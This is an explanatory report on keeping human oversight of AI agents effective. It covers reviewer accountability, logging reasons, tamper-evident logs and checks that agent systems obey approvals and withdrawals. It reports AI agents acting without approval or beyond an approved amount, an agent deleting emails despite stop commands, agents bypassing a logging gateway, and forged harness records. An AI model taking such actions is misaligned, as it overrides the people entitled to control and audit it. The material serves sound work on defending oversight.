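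Timing matters because people tend to defend decisions they have already committed to. The audience's views matter because people who know them can simply agree with them. Drug-alert menus fail most of these conditions. The doctor has usually chosen the drug before the warning appears, and may reasonably doubt that anyone will read the answer.

AI review has an extra difficulty when managers are known to want the agent's work approved quickly, because reviewers can guess which answer will please them. A company could reduce this problem by having someone outside the team read the reasons and by telling reviewers so in advance.

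In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong directions. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong directions. This is encouraging for oversight, but students in a short simulation differ from employees who have approved the same agent's commands for months. It also matters what people are accountable for, which for Robodebt's staff was the number of notices they issued.

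Reviewers can be held accountable for their process or for the outcome. *Process accountability* would mean asking the reviewer in the customer-records case whether they opened the list and checked what "dormant" meant. *Outcome accountability* would mean judging them by whether the deletion caused harm. In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favour process accountability, partly because people who fear a bad outcome may become defensive. Outcome accountability can also penalise a reviewer who followed a sensible process but was unlucky.

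Later work complicates that advice. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a ten-month forecasting tournament in which more than a thousand people were assigned to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for outcomes became more accurate than those who answered for process, while process accountability helped people share useful knowledge. But the forecasters repeatedly found out whether they had been right, whereas someone who reviews an agent's commands may see a dangerous one only a few times a year and may never learn about the ones they let through. Those outcomes are too sparse for reviewers to learn from or be judged on fairly, so process seems the better basis for accountability most of the time.

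### Reasons written after the decision

If reasons are missing, an organisation can ask for them later. Brown, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians' Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing*, did this for 160 prescriptions with no reason on file. They emailed the clinicians, usually within about eight days but sometimes as late as 23, and received answers for 62 of the prescriptions. In 18% of the answers, the clinician said they had made a diagnosis but not recorded it. A reader can't tell whether the clinician made that diagnosis at the time or thought of it when the email arrived, though the answer may well be true. Brown and colleagues also warn that the clinicians who replied may have been more conscientious than the rest, or may have given the answers they thought sounded best.

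The same thing can happen within seconds. A reviewer who has to enter a reason after clicking "approve" must find one that fits a decision they have already made. An AI can make this easier by supplying a fluent explanation to copy. A reason like "Old accounts, fits the policy" mostly just summarizes the agent's own case.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a position paper on delegating work to AI agents, proposes that every consequential choice come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that someone else can test. The reviewer might have written, "Approved because these customers are inactive. I would have refused if any of them had ordered in the past year." An investigator or the reviewer could check that condition against the order system in a minute, and writing it down might have prompted the reviewer to do so.

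Lumbroso acknowledges that a reviewer can invent such a condition as easily as any other reason, but an invented condition can fail a check. The paper's evidence is thin, since its examples of successful delegation come from Lumbroso's own projects and he presents them as illustrations. Still, the proposal requires only one more sentence from the reviewer and gives the investigator something better than a general statement of confidence.

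Written reasons have limits even when they are honest. Lumbroso discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges given the same risk score used their discretion in racially patterned ways. He argues that the system should have made each judge's reasons available for audit. He may be right, but a statistical study of many cases revealed the pattern, and judges can't write down a bias they are unaware of. An organisation therefore needs aggregate data on decisions as well as written reasons.

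### Giving one's own view before seeing the AI's

If an AI's recommendation shapes reviewers' reasons, an obvious remedy is to have them record their own view before they see the recommendation. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the AI.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Half saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their mind. Without telling the participants, the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% on the first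 ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Requiring people to write down an answer before seeing the AI's gave no overall advantage. In the last block, people who did this got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. The answers people wrote down first were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so seeing the AI's answers led them to abandon correct ones.

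Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants had learned at the start that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, and their confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

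The result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on cognitive forcing as a safeguard, but it is weaker evidence that forcing does harm. The gap in the last block is little more than one recording per person. In that block, the sound and the on-screen picture also came from different recordings, and this mismatch, rather than the AI's errors, may have confused people. The blocks always came in the same order, and a real AI rarely goes from 90% to zero in about half an hour. The result might also differ for image reading or treatment planning.

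A better argument for collecting reviewers' first answers is that other people can use them to monitor the AI. Suppose reviewers working alone are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is right 90% of the time, their first answers will match it in 70% of cases (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the AI becomes wrong every time, they will match it in only 25%. A program that tracked this figure could raise an alarm long before most reviewers noticed a problem. The final answers would show a much smaller drop, because reviewers would have shifted towards the AI's answers.

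Collecting first answers only works where reviewers can form a view of their own. A doctor can do this by listening to a heart, but the reviewer of the customer deletion had no opinion about the 1,200 accounts before the agent proposed deleting them. It also takes longer, so a company might do it for a sample of cases instead of all of them.

### If only overrides need a reason

The ICO's advice to log why a reviewer overrides an AI decision is sensible record-keeping, but it makes agreeing easier than overriding, because only reviewers who override have to write a reason. The antibiotic prompt also made one option easier by asking for a written reason for the other, but here the easier option is whatever the AI proposed.

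A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let p be the probability, in the reviewer's mind, that the proposal is wrong. Let A be the trouble the reviewer expects from a wrongful approval, B the trouble from a wrongful rejection, and r the effort of writing a reason. With no reasons required, a self-interested reviewer rejects when

p > B / (A + B)

If only rejections need a reason, the reviewer rejects when

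p > (B + r) / (A + B)

If A is worth six minutes of the reviewer's time and B and r are worth two minutes each, the rule raises the threshold for rejecting something from a 25% chance that it is wrong to a 50% chance. If mistakes cause the reviewer ten times as much trouble, the threshold rises only from 25% to 27.5%. So the rule does the most damage where the reviewer bears little of the harm, for example when the harm falls on customers who will call someone else months later.

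In signal-detection terms, requiring a reason only for rejections raises c, the reviewer's threshold for rejecting. It doesn't change d′, the reviewer's ability to tell good actions from bad ones, unless writing the reason also makes people look harder. The higher threshold pushes reviewers towards approval, which is the wrong direction if they already lean heavily that way, as Anthropic's testers do. If both choices need a reason, the effort of writing it, r, appears on both sides and cancels out.

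Reviewers who disagree with an AI may face legal risk as well as the extra work of typing a reason. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that mock juries sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist dismissed than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. A written reason for an override may help a doctor in that position, but it also documents the disagreement.

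### When other people can see how much a reviewer relies on AI

Decision records can show how often each reviewer agrees with the AI. Knowing this can change how reviewers work, in the opposite direction from the effort of typing reasons.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a contract extension that depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how far they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and were less accurate, even though they knew the evaluator was supposed to judge how accurate they would be with the AI's help. They feared that heavy reliance would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

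In that job the AI's advice was worth following, so ignoring it did harm. A reviewer who approves nearly everything might benefit from a little embarrassment. But disagreeing to look independent involves no more checking than agreeing to save time, so a manager can't tell from a change in the agreement rate whether review has improved without cases where someone knows the right answer. It would be safer to keep individual agreement rates out of performance reviews and use them only to choose which decisions to examine.

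### Free text, codes and reasons for some decisions

Free text holds more information than codes, if people write it. Brown and colleagues read the notes behind 2,298 antibiotic prescriptions that had no visit or infection code to explain them, and found a reason for 92%. But doctors wrote those notes as part of ordinary care, for colleagues who needed them, whereas the nonsense in the Saudi data came from a box that interrupted people who wanted to do something else.

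Codes are easy to count, so they can show that reviewers keep rejecting an agent's deletions for the same reason. They work best when the options name facts that a program can verify, such as "opened the list" or "confirmed with sales". The options should not include one like "approved after review", because it fits every case.

The main argument against always asking for a reason is the time it takes. At 20 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 prompts would take more than five and a half hours to write, while reasons for a randomly chosen 5% would take about 17 minutes.

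| When to ask | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | Treats approval and rejection alike | Slow, and likely to produce boilerplate |
| Overrides only | Shows what reviewers think the AI got wrong | Makes agreement cheaper |
| High-stakes actions, whether approved or rejected | Puts the effort where a mistake costs most | People or agents can split an action to stay below the limit |
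| A random sample, whether approved or rejected | Cheap, and doesn't favour either choice | Misses most of the rare, serious cases |

Combining the last two options seems most reasonable on this evidence, although none of the trials above tested that combination. The software should show the question before the reviewer chooses, so that nobody can skip it by clicking "approve", and it should not pre-fill the answer with the AI's explanation.

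A deliberately one-sided rule makes sense in one case, when a wrongful approval would be far worse than a delay. The company can then do what the antibiotic researchers did and demand a reason only from people who go ahead. To approve the deletion of 1,200 customer records, a reviewer would have to write what they had checked and what would have made them refuse, while refusing would take one click. Reviewers would then block more harmless clean-ups, and the company would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

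## Protecting the record against later changes

When the customer calls about her failed order, several people at the company have reasons to wish the record were different. The reviewer never opened the list, and whoever wrote the deletion policy defined "dormant" badly. The company also needs to reverse the approval, so it can't freeze the record. It has to let people change the decision while keeping the history of that decision intact.

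### Reversing a decision without rewriting it

The usual solution is an *append-only* log, to which people can add entries but never edit or remove them. To reverse an approval, a company adds an entry that points to the old one and records the new decision, who made it, when and why. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) design their log this way in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*. They haven't tested the design in production, but accountants have long corrected their ledgers in a similar way.

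A reversal should be added to the log as a new entry. If someone overwrote "approved" with "rejected" after a deletion had been carried out, the log would wrongly show that nobody had approved it. However, a reader who finds only the original entry will think the approval still stands, so the software should display the latest decision beside it. The software should also label clerical corrections, such as fixing a wrong reviewer code, separately from reversals.

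American drug regulation has a similar rule in Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers electronic records that companies keep under the Food and Drug Administration's rules. Its section *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires a computer-generated, time-stamped history of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information". Companies must keep this history at least as long as the record.

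The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 used to require stockbrokers to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The current text on eCFR lets brokers instead keep a complete, time-stamped history of changes from which they can re-create the original.

The SEC explained the change in the Federal Register (2022). Some brokers kept unalterable copies only to satisfy the rule and worked in other systems, and SEC staff usually asked for records from those systems too. Several commenters wanted a looser rule that called for "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted the rule to require a testable outcome, which is that the system can produce the original of a record that has since changed.

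A company can run the same test on its decision log by altering a trial entry and asking for the original. But the SEC also said its staff would ask for the unalterable copy if they suspected tampering. That is a sensible precaution, because anyone able to edit the history of changes could falsify it.

### From a hash to a chain

A *tamper-evident log* lets people detect later changes to the record. It relies on hashes, short codes that change whenever the data does. SHA-256, a common *hash function*, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a whole database. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

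Hashing each entry separately wouldn't help much, because someone who altered an entry could replace its hash as well. In a *hash chain*, each hash also covers the previous one. If rᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here are three entries from the customer-records case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
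|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R-07 approves deletion of 1,200 records; list not opened | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Database deletes 1,200 records | 7c1e | b04d |
| 3 | R-12 reverses the approval in entry 1; some customers still order | b04d | 29fa |

If someone changes entry 1 to read "list opened", its hash becomes, say, e583, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so the chain breaks. The forger can repair this link by recomputing entry 2, but that breaks the link to entry 3, so they must recompute entry 3 too. The chain is then consistent, but its last hash is no longer 29fa. Anyone outside the company who kept a copy of 29fa can show that the log has changed.

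Without that outside copy, the forgery goes undetected. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that checks and logs agents' actions, and concedes that the chain can't reveal that someone with privileged access has rewritten the whole database unless the last hash is stored elsewhere. The outside copy also reveals a much simpler attack, deleting entry 3, which removes the reversal but leaves the first two entries as a valid chain.

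Adding a secret key to the hashes makes forgery harder. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the software detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in a log of this kind. This result is unsurprising because it follows almost directly from the mathematics. It also covers only attackers who don't have the key, and the company that runs the log usually has it. The test deleted entries from the middle of the log, where deletions are easy to detect, and not from the end.

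### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove to the customer's lawyer that the approval is in the log, because the lawyer needs data about every later entry to follow the chain to its end. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach) calculates that proving one event's place in a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB with a hash chain. The paper's prototype, which arranged the hashes in a tree, needed 3 KB.

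A *Merkle tree* combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify one for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. For the three entries above, the company first hashes each entry by itself to get L₁, L₂ and L₃. Leaving out a marker that the specification adds to distinguish entries from pairs, it then computes

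N = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)

R = H(N ‖ L₃)

R is the *root*, and it changes if any entry changes. An *inclusion proof* consists of the hashes needed to get from one entry to the root. To prove that the approval is in the log, the company gives the lawyer entry 1 and the hashes L₂ and L₃. The lawyer hashes the entry to get L₁, combines it with L₂ to get N, combines N with L₃, and checks that the result equals R. The lawyer doesn't need to see the other two entries.

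Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, so an inclusion proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is about 640 bytes, compared with 32 MB for the hashes of all million entries.

A *consistency proof* shows that today's log still begins with everything in an earlier version. The log had two entries and root N after the deletion, and it has three entries and root R after the reversal. The company supplies L₃, and an auditor who kept N checks that H(N ‖ L₃) equals R. If someone had altered entry 1 in the meantime, the company couldn't find an L₃ that passed this check. According to Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

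Many companies could manage without the tree. A laptop can recheck a chain of a million five-kilobyte records in about a minute, which is fine for an auditor who is allowed to read every record. The tree becomes worthwhile when outsiders need to check single decisions or the log grows very large.

### Publishing the root

These proofs are only useful if the company can't quietly replace the root. Laurie and colleagues warn that different people may receive inconsistent versions of a log. For example, the company could give the customer a version that includes the reversal and give a regulator one that doesn't. If both can look up the same published root, only one version will match it.

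The root has to be stored somewhere the company doesn't control. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log that an operator runs within its own systems still requires people to trust the operator. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed limits on what agents may do, uses an outside service to timestamp the roots at regular intervals. A small company could email the root to its auditor every evening.

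Someone can change an entry undetected until the company publishes the next root. If it publishes at midnight, someone has more than 13 hours to rewrite an approval made at 10:21 a.m. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected unless someone examines the log, so someone also has to compare it with the published roots.

### What an intact log can't show

Like signatures, hashes protect an entry only after it is written, so the entry can still be false. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a harness, the program that runs an agent and records what it does. The researchers made the harness keep a hash chain while writing false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

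An intact log may also be incomplete. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an auditor can't detect missing actions from the log alone, however many signatures it carries. The same log could come from an agent whose every action was recorded or from one that also took a forbidden action and never recorded it. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness from its log without trusting the operator, but this can be true only of decisions that reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

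Records can have gaps without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. It had rejected those calls without recording them or the rejections, and the files still looked orderly. Careful readers often miss alterations. When the researchers altered 115 records and showed each to three people, the majority flagged only 37% of them as altered, and wrongly flagged 10% of the untouched originals.

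The log also cannot show that a reviewer thought about the decision. Zhao lists what an approver understood among the things that cannot be established even when every record is present.

### Finding missing entries

One way to detect omissions is to give every request a sequence number. If the log holds decisions on requests 16 and 18, an investigator knows to ask about 17. This works only if the number comes from outside the log, for example from the software that receives the agent's requests. A program that numbers entries as it writes them can leave one out without creating a gap.

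The other remedy is to compare the log with events that a different system recorded. The company would check that every deletion in the database's own history has a matching approval in the log, and that every approval has a matching deletion. Dai and colleagues tested this idea on agents' records by keeping a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. Using rules fixed in advance, their comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of 84 clean ones. On other records in five formats, it flagged 109 of 115 alterations. These results are much better than the human readers' results, although the tests covered coding agents, not human review decisions.

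Which second system the company should compare its log with depends on the type of human decision. If the log is missing an approval to delete data, the database will show a deletion that nobody seems to have authorised. A missing rejection leaves no trace in the database because nothing was deleted, so the company has to compare its log with the list of requests. To find missing records of dismissed alerts, it needs the monitor's own list of everything it flagged.

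A mismatch between records is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove misconduct. In a teaching example by Zhao, a mail system shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would call the case undecidable until another record shows which of these happened. Waiting for that evidence is also fairer to reviewers, because an approval missing from the log may have been lost in a server migration.

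### Who may write, read and correct entries

Outside checks work better if the people and programs whose actions are logged don't also control the log. Part 11 requires companies to limit access to authorised people and to check who has authority to alter a record. For review decisions, a sensible division of permissions would be as follows, with nobody allowed to edit an existing entry.

| Who | May add | May read |
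|---|---|---|
| The overseen AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reviewer | Own decisions, and corrections that point to them | Own cases |
| Second reviewer | Reversals | Reopened cases |
| Log administrator | Technical events only | Technical data |
| Outside auditor | Nothing | Roots, proofs and selected entries |

The log still has to include the AI's proposals and actions, but other software should write those entries. An agent that could add entries could invent an approval for itself, even if it couldn't edit old ones. Read access carries a subtler risk, because an agent could learn which reviewers approve quickly and send its requests when they are on duty.

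Kodathala puts the gateway and its log on a separate machine for which the agent has no password or key. This protects the entries, but the agent may still be able to act without creating one. When Kodathala left two agent systems' built-in tools switched on, the model used them to perform the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The company therefore has to block such workarounds as well as secure the log.

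The administrator is probably harder to guard against, because whoever maintains the machine can usually reach the files. Publishing the root hash doesn't prevent the administrator from changing them, but it lets someone else detect the change.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

If a former customer uses her right to erasure under the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, and the company deletes her details from entry 1, the hash changes and the chain breaks, just as it would after a forgery.

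Keeping personal details in the separate store described earlier avoids this problem if the log holds only a hash of them. The company can then delete the details and leave the hash in place, so the chain still verifies. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) takes this approach but cautions that whether it satisfies the law depends on the deployment and the jurisdiction.

A plain hash of the details may not keep them secret. If customer numbers have seven digits, a computer can hash all ten million possibilities in seconds and see which one matches. The company should combine the details with a long random number before hashing them, and destroy that number when it deletes the details.

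Backups are another problem, because some can't be edited. The company can encrypt each customer's details with a separate key and destroy the key when she asks for erasure. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains that this makes her details unreadable even in those backups. The keys must not be stored in the backups themselves, or restoring a backup would also restore the key.

Personal data also ends up in places such as a reviewer's written reason or the agent's explanation, so these belong in the erasable store. The record of an erasure can itself contain too much information. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for keeping excessive information about erasure requests in its logs. A request number and a time should normally be enough to record an erasure.

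After an erasure, an auditor can still confirm that the decision exists and that nobody has altered what remains, but can no longer check whether the decision was right for that customer. A company could abuse erasure to destroy evidence of its mistakes. The GDPR lets organisations keep data they need for legal claims, so the company should check for open complaints before it destroys a key. Someone other than the reviewer who made the decision should destroy the key.

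## Checking that the system obeys the recorded decision

A complete, unaltered log can still contain a decision that had no effect. For example, a reviewer clicks "reject" and the software stores the answer, but the action goes ahead because no later step reads that answer. The software can also fail to carry out an action that someone approved.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, audited AI agents for both failures. They hold a system to two obligations. *Refusal safety* means that nothing a person has denied takes effect after the decision, even if the system later reverses it. *Bounded authorization completeness* means that the system finishes every approved action within a set number of steps, provided that the action is still possible and the approval's conditions still hold. If A is the set of actions that the latest decision authorises and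 D is the set that has demonstrably happened, the system still owes

A \ D

A withdrawal removes actions from A, so the software has to work from the latest decision.

Deng and colleagues ran each case twice from the same starting data, once with an approval and once with a rejection, so that an agent could not pass both runs by always acting or never acting. They judged the runs by what had changed and ignored the agent's closing message.

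The tests covered three layers. The model has to produce the right command. The framework, ready-made software for building agents, has to pause for the reviewer and then resume. The workflow, the sequence of steps a company builds for itself, has to connect the reviewer's answer to the action.

| Layer | What they tested | Approved actions not completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
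| Model | Three models handling retail orders | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Framework | CrewAI, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Workflow | Public workflows built with n8n | None, because the test kept only workflows where approval worked | 4 of 59 |

### Approved work that never finishes

At the model layer, GPT-6.1-Sol left four approvals unfinished and Claude Haiku 5.5 left three, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. In one case, the model cancelled an order and then asked again about a second cancellation that the customer had already approved. In another, the model confused the address in the customer's profile with the address on the order. Some of the seven may not be faults. One model asked the customer to confirm a price difference in an exchange, which many customers would want.

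Approvals that restated the exact action instead of giving a general yes raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on a matched set of tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 did no better with these approvals. Deng and colleagues present the rewording as a way to locate the problem, not as a general fix.

The CrewAI failure came from the framework, not the model. When a workflow splits into parallel branches and one pauses for approval, the framework has to keep a record that the branches must rejoin. CrewAI kept the approval and the business data through the pause but lost that record, so it never scheduled the approved step. The same failure occurred after a router, a step that chooses which branch comes next. Deng and colleagues restored the missing bookkeeping in a copy of the code, and all 672 approved actions then completed.

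CrewAI probably doesn't lose half of all approvals in ordinary use. The 672 runs repeated 37 distinct actions under conditions the researchers chose, so they show that the fault exists but not how often companies encounter it.

Google's Agent Development Kit had a similar fault on a smaller scale. When an agent proposed two cancellations and the reviewer approved both in one reply, only one cancellation ran. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, but never when the two approvals arrived separately. Sending approvals separately therefore avoids the problem until the framework can match each answer to its own request.

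Failing to carry out an approved action can be harmful, even though it may look like the safer kind of failure. If a reviewer approves suspending a hijacked account and the system doesn't suspend it, the hijacker still has access while the log shows that someone dealt with the problem.

### Rejected actions that go ahead

n8n is a tool for building automated workflows out of ready-made steps. In three of the four failures, the workflow never tested the reviewer's answer. After a rejection, one sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social-media post.

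A workflow designer can easily forget to check whether the reviewer approved or rejected a request, and the workflow then continues even after a rejection. According to n8n's *Approvals* page, which describes a preview feature, a workflow that asks for approval through Slack resumes as soon as someone responds. Elastic documents a similar design for its own approval step, which returns "true" or "false" for later steps to check.

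The fourth workflow did follow its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" into the status field. Deng and colleagues changed the word to "Pending", and the workflow then obeyed the rejection. The other three need a step that checks the reviewer's answer. A company could also attach the review to the action, an option n8n offers for AI agents' tools. A denial then cancels the action, so nobody has to remember to add a separate check.

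All four workflows would pass an inspection that only checked for an approval step. The 6.8% failure rate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 16.2%. Deng and colleagues also chose their 100 candidate workflows for having interpretable approval paths, and 41 dropped out before the comparison. Companies' private workflows could fail more or less often.

Sometimes a rejection fails because it comes too late. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the approval request paused only its own branch, so an action in a parallel branch could run while the reviewer was still deciding. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models and tasks chosen to provoke the problem. It should be rarer in ordinary work, because the models mostly made their changes one at a time in more natural customer-service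 tasks.

Models can also act too early on their own. None of the models in Deng and colleagues' paired tests carried out a rejected action, although with 100 rejections per model, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. But an explicit rejection is an easy case. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models in a simulated bank where some actions needed approval. Of the 255 attempts to carry out such an action, 41 broke the approval rule. In 31 of these the model had no approval yet, and in the other ten the amount was wrong. In one case, Gemini 4 Argon sent $51,800 with approval for only $43,650, after reading that its request for a revised approval was still pending.

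GPT-6.1 Sol never disobeyed a rejection in the retail tests, but it broke the rule in 13 of its 63 attempts in the bank tests. Five of those were payments $20.47 below the approved amount, which is much less serious than paying without permission. Even so, a company can't rely on the model to wait for approval, so something outside the model has to hold the payment until the approval arrives.

### Withdrawing an approval before it takes effect

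A reviewer who changes their mind before the action runs should only need to reverse the approval. Deng and colleagues' banking tests, which used the Agno framework, show how this can fail.

In the first test, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then used up part of the reserve. The transfer still ran in all four approved runs with each of the three models, because the framework resumed the stored request without rechecking the balance.

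In the second test, the person approved one transfer and then wrote a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. The old transfer again ran in all four runs with every model. The approval belonged to a stored request that was waiting to resume, and the framework executed that request before anything processed the new message. In some runs, the replacement transfer never happened.

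The researchers used a few constructed cases and had to adapt the procedure for two of the models to reach the point they wanted to test. The results therefore don't show how often banks would face this failure. But it occurred with three different models, which suggests that the framework caused it.

A similar failure happened outside the laboratory in February 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces messages from Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, who had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete but not to act until she said so. Her inbox was so large that the software compressed the conversation, her instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. She typed "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to her computer. Her original instruction and the stop commands she typed existed only as text in a conversation. OECD's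 *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Telling an agent that its permission has been withdrawn helps if the message arrives in time and the agent reads it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) withdrew permissions, or changed facts the permissions depended on, while agents were working. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks through an action it was no longer authorised to take. With a notice, it did so once. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 15 times even with a notice, mostly because it had sent the final command before any notice could reach it.

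A check by the system that carries out the action is more dependable. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, coding agents fixed a bug and published the result after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. When the publishing service checked only that the software hadn't changed, three models published in all 12 runs. When it also checked the permission, none did. Success scores can hide this problem. In customer-service tasks, the benchmark's official scorer gave full marks for changes made after permission was withdrawn, because it checked only the final database.

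### Stopping the customer deletion in time

Suppose the company runs large deletions at 10 p.m., when few people use the database. The reviewer approves the 1,200 deletions at 10:21 a.m. At 3 p.m. a colleague in sales mentions that some of those customers order through another system, and the reviewer withdraws the approval. The deletions are still seven hours away, so none of them should happen.

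If the reviewer withdraws by writing to the agent, the agent may reply that it understands while the job stays in the queue, so the withdrawal has to cancel the pending job directly. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that sending a cancellation isn't enough because another program may already have accepted the job or hold its own credentials for running it. In their tests, actions that were already scheduled still went through after a cancellation unless the system receiving them also blocked them. The database should therefore refuse the job, and the reviewer's screen should show "cancelled" only once the database has confirmed the block.

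The company might also let the sales colleague stop the job directly. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents suspend a planned action when something blocks it, accepts weaker proof of identity for a command to stop than for a new permission. That seems sensible here, because a needless stop only delays a clean-up. Restarting the job should still require someone with the authority to approve it.

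At 10 p.m. the database needs to check that a valid approval exists for this exact action. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry showing that R-07 approved something isn't enough, because it doesn't identify what the approval covered. In the paper's design, a separate program holds the password for the action and compares the pending action with the approved version. Any later change to the action makes the approval invalid. For the deletion, that program would compare the hash of the customer list with the hash in the decision record. If the agent could get the password, it could bypass the comparison.

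Such mismatches occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about AI agents' approvals. In 12 of them, the software did something the approval didn't cover even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, it ran a command with arguments that the approval prompt didn't show.

The approval should also expire, in this case at midnight. If the withdrawal gets lost and a fault delays the job until the next morning, the expiry still prevents the deletion. A shorter limit would be safer, but reviewers would have to renew approvals more often, and Anthropic's testers became less careful as prompts accumulated. Silence should not count as consent. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) recommends sending an unanswered request to someone else when its deadline passes, without releasing the payment. *HGC* (2026) adds that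 an approval should permit only one attempt, so that a retry can't repeat the action.

Conditions need a fresh check too. Refusing the job if anything had changed since the morning would be too strict, because most changes are harmless, such as a corrected spelling in an address. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 1,600 cases where a change didn't affect whether an action was safe. A rule that blocked the action after any change to the system stopped it in every case, and a rule that looked for changes to the relevant record stopped it in 80%. A check of the actual safety conditions stopped it in none, and caught every unsafe action that those conditions covered.

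The check and the deletion have to happen in one step. When Zheng and colleagues changed something between the check and the action, checking worked no better than not checking.

Rechecking also covers only the conditions someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers outside the stated conditions, and the check missed all five. The company's deletion policy has the same weakness because it defines dormant customers by their logins. At 10 p.m. the database would show no logins for any of the 1,200, and all of them would be deleted. Only the reviewer's withdrawal prevents that, because the reviewer has learned something the policy leaves out.

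Afterwards, the company should compare the decision with the state of the database. Since the reviewer withdrew the approval, all 1,200 records should still be there. If the approval had stood, only those 1,200 should be gone. A database can do more than the command specifies, for instance by automatically deleting a customer's open orders along with the customer, and still report success. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system that holds a change before it becomes final, compares it with what the person approved, and cancels it if the two differ. On 206 business tasks, it let through every correct change and blocked every incorrect one they tried. This works for databases, which can hold changes this way, but not for an email that has already been sent.

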